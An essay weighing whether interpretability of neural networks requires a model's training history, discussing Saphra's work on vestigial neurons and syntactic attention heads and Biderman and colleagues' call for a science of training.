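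History still matters to some explanations. Siegel and Craver say that one can also explain the kidney's abilities by describing its development or evolution, and that mechanists accept both kinds of explanation. The OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, similarly distinguishes the question of how children develop the capacity to recall events from that of how people store memories of them. A description of the present parts answers only the second question.

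### Saphra's arguments

Saphra thinks that looking only at finished models often gives wrong answers even about those models. *Interpretability Creationism*, her 2023 essay in The Gradient, compares this approach to studying animals without considering evolution. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost the use it had earlier in training.

Her main example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. She tells Quanta Magazine that preventing a network from developing these neurons during training improves its performance, even though it would be natural to assume that the classifier needs them. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, cite later work that traced these neurons to early training.

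Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* argues that a vestigial part can become entangled with the rest of the network, so switching the neurons off in the finished network may not show whether they are useful. Suppose one head adds 5 to a number that affects the output, and another subtracts 5. Disabling either one changes the number by 5, so each seems important, but disabling both leaves the number unchanged.

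This is a good warning about tests that disable one part at a time, but the cancellation depends only on the present weights, so a researcher could find it by disabling pairs of heads. The number of tests grows quickly with group size, since 100 heads form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A record of when each head changed could suggest which groups to try. History can therefore help a researcher find out what the finished network does, but it isn't strictly necessary for that. A researcher does need history to call a part vestigial, because that means the part once had a use.

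Saphra's grammar example is more complicated and concerns masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Some of their attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Across 25 separately trained models, she and her co-authors found no significant correlation between how well the heads did this and how good the model was at grammar. When they followed training, however, they saw these heads form abruptly after about 20,000 steps and scores on a grammar test jump straight afterwards. Encouraging the heads to form sooner brought the jump forward, and suppressing them left the models persistently poor at grammar.

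These experiments are strong evidence that the heads help a model acquire grammar. They're weaker evidence that a finished model still uses those heads, because changing the training changes both the course of learning and the final weights. Saphra notes that a trait can be needed on the way to a solution, as webbing for gliding may come before wings. So the experiments mainly support the claim that history is needed to explain how the ability developed. They also help predict what a change in training would do.

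In another of her cases in The Gradient, she and her colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds. The finished classifiers fell into clusters that behaved differently on new kinds of data. The researchers suspected that the runs had ended in separate basins. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape, a basin is a valley that a run may be unable to leave. But perhaps one cluster just contained slower runs that would later join the other.

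Earlier checkpoints helped to settle this. Models near the centre of either cluster became more closely connected to their own cluster as training went on, while some others moved to the better one. This explains how the finished classifiers came to differ, but it gives less support to the claim that prediction needs history. A classifier's present position in its cluster already helps to forecast whether it will stay, and the researchers could have trained the finished classifiers for longer to see whether they changed clusters.

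Saphra's proposal is milder than her title. She recommends repeating an analysis on several checkpoints. She grants that researchers can establish some claims from the finished model alone, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that the model retains some kind of information. She also says that observing training isn't enough for causal claims, which require interventions.

### A science of training and the history of one model

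Biderman and colleagues have a broader aim. They want a theory that explains why training produces the behaviour it does, and they propose three signs of progress towards one:

- predicting a model's properties from its training setup, ideally before the run begins;
- noticing during a run that something is going wrong, and correcting it;
- choosing the desired properties first and designing training that reliably produces them.

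They illustrate what is missing with the image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts. This made the pictures more varied, but it didn't remove the bias from the model or help developers tell which training data would prevent the problem next time.

This is a strong argument for studying how training works, but a weaker one for needing a particular model's past. Physicists had to watch many falling objects to discover the laws of motion, but someone who knows those laws and a ball's present state can predict its path without knowing how it was thrown. Similarly, a theory of training might let developers predict a model's future from its present weights and the data it will see next.

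A result cited by Biderman and colleagues illustrates the difference. Partly trained checkpoints of a model are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the model will have memorized by the end of training. Biderman and colleagues take this to suggest that the trajectory contains information that comparing endpoints misses. But a partly trained checkpoint is the state of its own run at that moment. To show that the earlier trajectory also matters, one would have to show that adding earlier checkpoints improves the forecast.

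This objection is not among the rival views they answer, which are that engineering is enough without theory, that networks are too complex for theory, that AI systems can do the research themselves, and that safety work can't wait for deeper understanding. On the last point, they concede that quick fixes are often necessary and say that a science of training should supplement them. Trott, who largely agrees with them, treats a model's causal history as one kind of evidence among others and doesn't expect it to solve every problem of interpretation.

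Biderman and colleagues draw the needed distinction when they discuss data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Others estimate how much each example influenced one particular model, given the run that produced it. These estimates can differ because examples used late in training have more influence. The order of the data in that run matters only for explaining that model, and a general theory of training can average over it.
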